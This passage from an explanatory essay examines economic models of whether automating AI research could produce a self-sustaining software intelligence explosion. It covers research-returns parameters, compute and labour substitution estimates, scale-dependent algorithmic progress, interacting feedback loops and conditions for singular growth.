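Ord and Tadepalli both limit λ to at most one because it represents duplicated work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though each new researcher made the others more productive. Jones allows any positive λ, but a value of 1.40 has strange consequences. If the research workforce grew from thousands to millions when AI took over, it would imply that progress immediately became about 16,000 times faster.

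Chan and colleagues avoid that result because they leave out the initial jump and start from today's speed, which makes their projection cautious in this respect. Their choice of λ is not cautious, because a lower value with the same r would slow the acceleration considerably. With r and the first doubling unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would come at 23 months if λ = 1 and at 37 months if λ = 0.6. With λ = 0.6, efficiency would also have to rise almost a millionfold before progress was ten times faster, compared with a few hundredfold in the original calculation. A year and a half is therefore a fairly fast result among those possible with an r of 1.4.

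Any fixed λ may also be unreliable here. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, and that nobody knows whether they hold for enormous amounts of research labour. Some problems must be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available, so the effective λ would fall as the workforce grew. A formula fitted to thousands of human authors would then overstate what millions of AI researchers could do.

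### More researchers or better ones?

Ord's main criticism of the substitution L = K × A is that it makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and so more numerous, without making any of them more intelligent. He calls the result a "labour explosion". If such a model diverged, it would predict an unlimited number of researchers of today's ability, but not the ultraintelligent machine that Good described.

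Ord accepts that counting researchers avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, and he still sees the model as a possible lower bound on what could happen.

But a model can serve as a lower bound only if the growth it describes could happen, and this depends on whether a large number of researchers can make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible in AI research. Jones's equation measures all research labour on one scale, so it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, if a research step is beyond one copy of an AI system, a million copies may not manage it either.

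The effect on the forecast could go either way. Chan and colleagues observe that if many mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, an improvement in ability is worth more than the same proportional increase in numbers. Gains in capability would then enlarge the effective workforce faster than L = K × A allows, and the true returns would be higher than in the model. Gains in efficiency would be worth less, because they only add copies that get stuck at the same steps. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could run ten times as many AI researchers while the one step still done by people held up the rest of the work.

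## What happens when research also needs compute and human work?

The equation L = K × A makes research labour the only input to AI progress, but research also needs compute and human work. Testing a better training method takes chips, and an AI system that runs the test may still need a person to decide what to try next. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips and the number of people stay the same. The outcome then depends on whether the extra AI labour can make up for the inputs that don't grow.

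### A ceiling, or none

Economists usually study this problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two inputs, experimental compute E and research labour L, it is:

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is effective research effort, which replaces L in Jones's equation. The weight γ, between zero and one, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

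Suppose the inputs have equal weights and a developer starts with one unit of each, so R is one. The developer then adds AI labour but no compute. The table gives the resulting R.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.47 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 16.6 | 31.6 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 88.4 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
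| Ceiling | 2 | 512 | none | none |

With σ = 0.5, R = 2 ÷ (1/E + 1/L). As labour grows, 1/L approaches zero and R approaches 2E, so only more compute can raise R beyond that. With σ = 2, R is the square of the average of √E and √L, so extra labour keeps raising it however scarce compute is. With σ = 1, R = E^γ × L^(1−γ). R still has no ceiling, but in this example, where γ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raises it only tenfold.

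Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below one, but the ceiling can be very high if σ is close to one. With σ = 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort to 16.6 times its starting level, while the ceiling is 512 times. Software might well reach its own limits before research effort gets near that ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion when AI can do everything a human researcher does and compute is fixed. If σ is above one, r still has to exceed one. If σ equals one, r × (1−γ) has to exceed one. If labour and compute have equal weights, r then has to exceed two, and the value of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used is enough only if labour's weight is above 71%.

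If σ is below one, research effort eventually stops rising, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers would produce accelerating progress even without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and Jones's estimates of β for computer chips and for the whole US economy are both positive.

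### Tasks that only people can do

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already used this kind of function to study the automation of research. They started from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share. Growth may therefore depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well. They point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

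In their model, producing ideas takes many different tasks, and machines can do some of them. Here σ measures how easily more output from one task can make up for a shortage in another, and they assume it is below one. If machines can do only a fixed share of the tasks, the amount of human work eventually limits research, however many machines there are. A one-time increase in automation raises the amount of research, but long-run growth then returns to its old rate.

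They put σ below one because, if it were higher, researchers would not be a necessary input, and accumulating machines would make growth explode even without further automation. This argument is sensible for the economy as a whole, where no such explosion has happened, but it is little evidence of how well AI labour can replace experimental compute inside an AI company.

The number of researchers still limits output at every stage, but continued automation keeps raising that limit. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that machines do 90% of research tasks at no cost. The researchers all move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people, and total research output is 100 times what the same people could produce without machines. When machines do 99% of the tasks, it is 10,000 times. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number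 of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, a σ below one therefore does not rule out lasting progress, although it does in Whitfill and Wu's. Whitfill and Wu keep the weights on labour and compute fixed, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' model automation steadily reduces the weight on human work. But Aghion and colleagues also assume that machines stay plentiful because a growing economy keeps building them, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays fixed.

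### More AI researchers, or more things they can do?

Tadepalli adapts the model to AI research by replacing machines with a fixed stock of inference compute. In this version, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, because each separately limits research.

The table applies the model to a company with 1,000 human researchers and σ = 0.5. It gives the company's total research capacity, measured in human researchers, when everyone works where they are most useful. One AI researcher here means enough inference compute to match one person on the tasks that AI can do.

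| Share of tasks AI can do | 10,000 AI researchers | 1 million | 100 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,640 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 92,500 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 926,000 | 9,110,000 | 10,000,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, going from 10,000 AI researchers to 100 million raises capacity by only 10%. The extra AI researchers are like the first-year students in Tadepalli's example, who can't replace Alec Radford however many there are. In the model, compute contributes nothing to tasks beyond AI's abilities, so those tasks limit total capacity.

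Capability can't replace efficiency either. With 10,000 AI researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing. The company still has 11,000 workers in total, human and AI, and greater capability only spreads the same AI researchers over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they are the only way to get more AI researchers when the number of chips is fixed.

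The model expresses both kinds of progress in terms of A, which here stands for a general level of AI technology with no natural units, and not for algorithmic efficiency:

research output per unit of inference compute = c × A^η

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

The constant c sets the starting level. The exponents are elasticities, so when A rises by 1%, each unit of inference compute produces about η% more research on the tasks AI can do, and the human-only share shrinks by about μ%. With μ = 0.5, for example, the human-only share halves every time A quadruples.

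With fixed chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A^η. The ceiling that people impose is their number divided by the human-only share raised to the power 1/(1−σ), so it grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of these two rates. For progress to keep accelerating, even the slower one must outpace the rising difficulty of ideas, which gives two conditions:

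efficiency: λη/β > 1

capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

If η is one, the efficiency condition is that r is above one, as in the standard model. The capability condition is new, and it is easier to meet when σ is closer to one, because a shortage of human work on some tasks then limits research less.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the standard model gives an r of 1.2 and endless acceleration. If we also set η = 1, μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the efficiency return is still 1.2, but the capability return is only 0.72. Progress may accelerate for a while, but it slows once the remaining human tasks become the main constraint. Making η ten times larger would not prevent this. The slowdown disappears only if μ rises above about 0.42.

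Tadepalli acknowledges two weaknesses in the model. It still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so the problem of the students recurs on a smaller scale. The model would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only a cheaper way of choosing them. The human-only share also never reaches zero, so the model is unsuitable for studying fully automated research.

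A larger omission is experimental compute. AI researchers in the model never have to wait for chips to test their ideas on, so a real shortage of chips could stop an explosion even if both conditions hold.

### How much do experiments hold research back?

There are plausible arguments for and against the view that more labour can make up for limited compute. A company with plenty of labour could choose its experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that someone must eventually test an idea in a large, expensive run, however much thought goes into it first.

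Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter by measuring σ for labour and experimental compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest they can easily substitute compute for labour.

They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They then regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to compute prices, allowing for permanent differences between companies.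 The slope is an estimate of σ.

This baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, labour can easily replace compute, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

Their other model uses the number of experiments, instead of the amount of compute, as an input to research. As the largest AI models grow, a convincing test of a new method may have to grow with them. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its experimental compute divided by the compute it uses to train its frontier model, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments.

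With experiments as the input, σ was estimated at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

### Why the same data give two answers

As a simplified example, suppose a company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute halves, and the company triples its spending on compute. It now has six times as much compute per researcher at half the price, which implies a σ of about 2.6.

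Now suppose that the company buys the same chips as in the previous calculation, but frontier models have grown in the meantime, so each experiment needs ten times as much compute. An experiment then costs five times as much as before, so the company runs 40% fewer of them despite tripling its spending. That is a small cut for such a large price rise, which implies a σ of about 0.3.

The real companies similarly spent a growing share of their money on compute while compute became cheaper and frontier experiments became more expensive. This suggests that compute is a good substitute for other inputs if we go by the price of compute, but hard to do without if we go by the cost of a frontier experiment.

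Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Accounting for the size of frontier models reduced σ from 2.58 to about zero, but it should not have changed the slope if the baseline model were correct. The baseline estimate also falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the data begin in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. But their theory rules out an explosion when σ is below one and β is positive, although the ceiling could be very high.

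The frontier-experiments model has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of experiments constant by construction. Once training compute is taken into account, the estimate of σ depends entirely on how the companies' headcounts changed with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot over time.

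The ratio is doubtful even for 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year, and that only about 10% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so the ratio would be closer to nine to one than one to three. The error would not affect the slope if the ratio had been nine to one in every year, because it would be a constant factor. But if experiments took a growing share of compute, both estimates of σ would change.

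### What would settle it?

Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest better ways to measure σ. Ideally, an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if the company varied AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

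The survey might not be precise enough to estimate σ. In the example at the start of this section, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could guess the effect that accurately. A hundredfold increase in labour would make the difference obvious, because research effort would roughly double if σ is 0.5 and rise thirtyfold if σ is 2, but only AI labour is cheap enough for an experiment on that scale.

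Choosing between the two models also requires records of the size of companies' experiments each year, and of how well the small ones predicted the results of full training runs. The frontier-experiments model is closer to the truth if experiments had to grow in step with frontier models, while the baseline model is closer if small experiments remained reliable as frontier models grew.

The answer could also change if AI systems doing research become better than people at extrapolating from small runs, an ability that Whitfill and Wu treat as constant. The same chips would then support more useful experiments, which would raise the ceiling that compute imposes, just as automation raises the ceiling that human work imposes.

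### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments may not be enough if improvements that matter in large models don't show up in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without innovations that developers had adopted by 2023. Most of these innovations individually cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the ones that worked equally well at any scale reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

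By contrast, the gain from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. Before 2017, developers commonly used LSTMs, networks that process text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 models gives a 352-fold gain. Developers also learned to balance model size against training data, which brought another 3.7-fold gain at that scale and less in smaller models.

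On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that the study reconstructs. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments, where the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap with transformers. But the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in how the designs scale is 25% larger or smaller than measured.

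Algorithmic efficiency is hard to capture in a single number because it can depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer discovers no new algorithms and trains the same modern transformer design with more compute each year. The design's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM of equal performance, but it stays at about twice that of a plainer transformer.

Some of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress may therefore result from growing compute, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. A value of r estimated from historical data could then be too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute is fixed by definition.

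Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to a million adds nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

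They also give a reason to doubt that AI research would get stuck in this way. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If their supply were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that use it better, as university researchers with few chips already do. We can't rule this out from the historical record, since nearly all the companies that produced it were scaling up.

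A fixed supply of compute can also be large. If developers had discovered the transformer in 2023, with no prospect of more chips, they would still have achieved the full 352-fold gain and missed only the further gains from training larger models. Scale dependence is a serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion if new ideas need more compute than developers already have, but a much smaller one if those ideas work at today's scale.

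Developers would still have to find those ideas. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation can look unimpressive in small tests and show its value only in large ones, which supports the frontier-experiments model. Their own small experiments were enough to show that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but they knew in advance which design had succeeded. A million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to decide which of their untested ideas were worth a large run.

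## What happens when several feedback loops run together?

Assuming a fixed stock of chips is useful for studying what software can do alone, but AI companies buy more chips every year. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for them and may help engineers design better ones. Together, these feedback loops may be strong enough to sustain an acceleration even if none of them could alone.

### Multiplying and adding

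Cunningham and colleagues draw the process as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce and an elasticity giving the arrow's strength. In their baseline model, training compute is fixed, and existing algorithms affect the search for new ones in two ways. They directly change how hard the next improvement is to find, as in Jones's equation. They also make AI more capable, which helps it find new algorithms. This second effect is the "core feedback loop".

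Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, raises capability, C, by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in C makes algorithms improve 0.8% faster. Elasticities multiply along a loop, so a 1% rise in A speeds up improvement by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% through the core loop. If the same rise also speeds up improvement by 0.4% directly, the total is 0.8%, because the effects of separate loops add.

This total plays the role of p in the earlier table of linear, exponential and singular growth, so progress accelerates only if it exceeds one. With a total of 0.8, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 13%. If AI were more useful in research, so that a 1% rise in C made algorithms improve 1.4% faster, the core loop would contribute 0.7 and the total would be 1.1. Each doubling of A would then raise the growth rate by 7%. The general condition is:

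direct effect of A + (effect of A on C × effect of C on improvement) > 1

The earlier condition that r must exceed one is the special case where the direct effect is 1 − β and the core loop adds λ.

This method requires only the current elasticities, not the full equation for how people, AI and compute combine, which nobody knows. Cunningham and colleagues use it to calculate a threshold of about 15% more research effort for each point gained on an index of AI capabilities. But elasticities can change. For example, a shortage of experimental compute would weaken the effect of capability on new algorithms, and a total above one today could fall below one.

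### Revenue, compute and data

In the economic loops, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for data and for compute to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers. "Output" can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company.

This is already happening among AI companies. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. If a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and one with 10% grows 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold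 in the next, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so the loop currently depends largely on investors' expectations. It could therefore outpace revenue for years, or stop abruptly if investors lost confidence.

There is little evidence so far of a strong loop in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

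To include these loops, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the baseline condition so that the core loop divided by one minus the direct effect must exceed one. In the first example, this gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. The economic loops add to this figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and that a company's purchases of compute and data grow at the same rate as its revenue.

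- If 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 0.6%, this loop adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. It needs no new algorithms at all.
- More compute for experiments and AI researchers also speeds up the search for algorithms. If 1% more of it makes them improve 0.3% faster, this adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.125, where one 0.5 is the effect of A on capability and the other is the effect of capability on revenue.

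The sum is 1.09. No part of it would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they just do.

### When software and hardware research help each other

Adding up separate effects can mislead when several quantities build up at once and each affects how fast the others improve. Suppose AI does research on both software and chips, with the following effects (the numbers are invented).

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
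|---|---|---|
| Software improves faster by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Chips improve faster by | 0.3% | 0.8% |

If only software gets 1% better, it then improves 0.8% faster. That is less than the 1% needed to keep its growth rate steady, so progress fades. The same is true if only chips get better. But if both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster (0.8% from its own gain and 0.3% from the other's), so both growth rates rise.

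The figure 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of this table. In a less symmetrical table, software and chips would gain by different amounts, and one has to find the mix of gains that the table magnifies without changing its proportions. The eigenvalue is the magnification. A table of this kind can have several such mixes, and the one with the largest eigenvalue takes over in the long run. The test that Cunningham and colleagues take from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, is therefore:

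ρ(M) > 1

M is the table, or matrix, and ρ is its dominant eigenvalue. The test accounts for whether each effect feeds back to its source. If better software helped engineers design chips but better chips did nothing for software research, the 0.3 in the top row would be zero and the eigenvalue would drop to 0.8.

Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can offset diminishing returns because advances in one field raise productivity in others, and because higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces singular growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not overturn this result, provided that automation advances fast enough. It is unknown whether it would, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which tasks will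 stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

For a simpler case, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a shortcut in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, adding up the value of r for each loop and checking whether the total exceeds one. The table above is consistent with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5 in both fields, so r is 0.6 in each and 1.2 in total. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software and chips each about 1.5 times better. The AI workforce depends on the product of the two, so it grows 2.3-fold, more than the doubling of effort that produced it.

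They apply the rule to three loops and assume that regulation and other human obstacles do not interfere.

| Loop | r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1 | 50% | |
| Chip technology (AI designs better chips) | well above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production (AI and robots build more chips) | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

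The paper calls itself a rough research note, and its estimate for chip technology shows why. It starts with a historical r of about 5, which matches the β of 0.2 that Jones's figures imply for chips if λ is one. It cuts this to 3 because researchers' thinking is only part of what goes into hardware research, doubles it because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because easy discoveries are running out. Each step is a judgement, though r would stay above one even with fairly large errors in any of them. That conclusion would not hold if chips turned out to be close to their physical limits, as many experts expect for current designs.

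The combined chances are also lower than they would be if the loops were independent. With independent chances of 50% and 65%, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one loop is strong enough. The authors expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent, because every loop will be weaker if extra intelligence does little to help research.

### Months for software, years for factories

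Even when an eigenvalue is above one, how soon growth speeds up depends on how long each loop takes. The software loop is the quickest. Chan and colleagues note that companies can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, although a long training run can take three months or more. The chip production loop is the slowest, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, because it requires new factories. Economic loops also depend on new factories. One company can buy more chips as soon as it has the money, but if all companies try to, they have to wait for manufacturers to make more.

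In the example with a total of 1.09, progress might slow for several years before it accelerated. The core loop, at 0.67, would fade while the new factories were still under construction. Someone who measured AI progress during those years could easily conclude that the feedback was too weak, even though its slower parts had not yet had time to take effect. If the software loop is strong enough alone, however, it could run its course before hardware makes much difference. This is why Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calculations with real data.

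### Better algorithms without better everything else

The core loop depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, not at nursing, management or most other useful work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow kind, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which raises economic output. Only the narrow kind appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

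Suppose the total for algorithms is 1.1, so each doubling of A raises its growth rate by 7%. Suppose also that each doubling makes broad capability 13% less responsive to further gains in A. Broad capability's growth rate then falls by about 7% with each doubling, even though algorithms are improving faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the change in responsiveness a "superelasticity". Here it is −0.2, and adding it to 1.1 gives 0.9. Growth in broad capability slows because this sum is below one.

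Data is the most likely reason for such a gap. AI companies have trained their models largely on internet text, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits this method because an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, the equivalent may be a laboratory experiment that is slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

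Researchers disagree about how serious the data limit is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers can make some of these improvements only once, such as filtering out bad text, but AI might take over others, such as building practice tasks for models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less. A narrow acceleration might even solve the problem if AI discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

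A narrow acceleration should show up first in tasks whose results are quick and easy to check. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, looked for such an acceleration in public records up to August 2026. It found a sharp rise in discoveries of security flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. Mathematics had sped up too, though METR found it hard to say by how much. But METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including a chess program and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

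That counts somewhat against the idea that algorithms, which the core loop has to improve, will lead the way, but it is far from decisive. People may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws, and AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret. METR considers it quite plausible that algorithmic discoveries are accelerating inside the companies without appearing in public records.

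### Growth spurts

Even among algorithms, AI is likely to be better at improving some than others, and the acceleration may then be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two parts whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps to improve only A₂. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, 90 of them in the AI-assisted part. A 1% efficiency gain in that part raises overall efficiency by about 0.9%, so the feedback is strong at first. As the assisted part comes to need less compute, further gains in it matter less. Once it needs only 10 units, the unassisted part accounts for half of the total, and a 1% gain adds only 0.5%. However much AI improves the assisted part, training can never take less than 10 units.

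The acceleration ends well before that. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, as before, and the rest of the loop has a strength of one. If s is the assisted part's share of the cost, overall growth speeds up only while 0.4 + s − (1 − s) is above one. The last term is subtracted because the share itself shrinks. At the start s is 0.9 and the sum is 1.2. The sum falls to one when s is 0.8, when the assisted part costs 40 and the total is 50. Overall efficiency has only doubled by then, out of a possible tenfold gain. After that, growth slows unless AI starts to help with the other part.

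METR quotes a 2025 announcement that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI system for improving programs, had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to perfect. If a program uses a chip at 50% of the efficiency that is physically possible, no number of human or AI researchers can more than double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still be far from their limits. The length of a spurt therefore depends on which kind of algorithm AI is good at improving.

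### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. If h is the share within the agents' reach, the share still unpicked is:

h × e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − h) × e^(−ux)

Here x is spending on people and y is spending on agents, while u and v measure how quickly each finds improvements per dollar. The table uses invented numbers, in which agents can reach 30% of the apples and search ten times as fast as people for the same money.

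| Spending | Left unpicked by people alone | Left unpicked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | 81% |
| $20,000 | 82% | 74% |
| $50,000 | 61% | 70% |
| $100,000 | 37% | 70% |

Agents are ahead until each side has spent about $34,000. With twice that budget, people would leave 50% of the apples and agents would still leave 70%, so someone who stopped the comparison at $34,000 would wrongly conclude that agents are as good as people.

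A company that wanted the most improvement for its money would use agents first and switch to people after spending about $13,500, when another dollar would buy the same improvement from either. From then on, people find the remaining improvements at the same percentage rate as they would have without agents, so the agents produce only a one-time jump. A new model with a longer reach produces another jump, although frequent releases could make the jumps look like smooth growth.

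This model also shows a weakness in the graph method, which describes the state of algorithms by a single number. Two companies could have equally efficient algorithms, but if one has already used agents to make the easy improvements, it will gain much less from running them again. An elasticity measured while many easy improvements remain would therefore be too high once they have been made.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, has produced both deep and shallow improvements. In October 2024, human contributors cut training time by 21% with Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters that developers have since used to train far larger models. Cunningham and Shetty describe AI contributions up to early 2026 as shallow by comparison. One of them saved about 1% by replacing slow loops in the code with faster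 library functions.

METR (2026) used the same contest to measure where agents fall behind people. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that people need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. It then had agents work on the March 2026 version of the program. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but even the best agents were better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,000.

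The results fit the model, but they aren't an independent test of it, because Cunningham and Shetty also worked on this study. METR measured agents working alone, so people who use agents might do much better than either people or agents alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which should reach apples that the earlier ones couldn't, according to the apple-picking model.

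Whether such jumps can sustain themselves depends on where the apples are. In the self-improving version of the model, each apple the robot picks makes the next robot taller. Suppose an extra centimetre of reach brings three more apples within range, and each apple adds 0.4 centimetres. One centimetre then leads to 1.2 in the next generation, then 1.44, and the gains keep growing. Higher up, where an extra centimetre might bring only two apples within range, it leads to 0.8 and then 0.64. Apples that people pick also add to the robot's height, so human researchers could carry it past a sparse stretch of the tree where its own gains would have died out.

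## Can growth approach infinity, or does the length of each cycle prevent it?

In the standard growth model, efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if r is above one. Tadepalli's model also reaches infinity in finite time, under the same conditions that make acceleration self-sustaining. Ord argues that self-sustaining acceleration leads to infinity in these models only because of the kind of equation modellers have chosen. Growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date, and he expects this to be the normal result once a model includes the time each cycle of improvement takes.

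### How a smooth curve reaches infinity

Suppose A improves at a speed f(A), which depends only on the current level of A and is always positive. A small gain, dA, then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives the time A needs to become infinite:

time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If A grows at the rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value of A to infinity. Growth is singular if this time is finite. With f(A) = A², a start at A = 2 and time measured in years, it is six months. With f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, it is infinite.

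Ord's main example of a case in between is f(A) = A × log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a given level rises in line with log(log A), which has no upper limit. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It passes 10^100 before the end of the sixth year but is still finite. If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = A × (log A)², growth diverges after about 17 months.

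In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already found that multiplying by further nested logarithms, such as log(log A), speeds growth up further without making it diverge. Raising the last factor to any power above one does make it diverge.

Few equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. Ord suggests one way such growth could occur. A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another. But he concedes that duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of this range. The case would matter little if improvement really were a smooth process.

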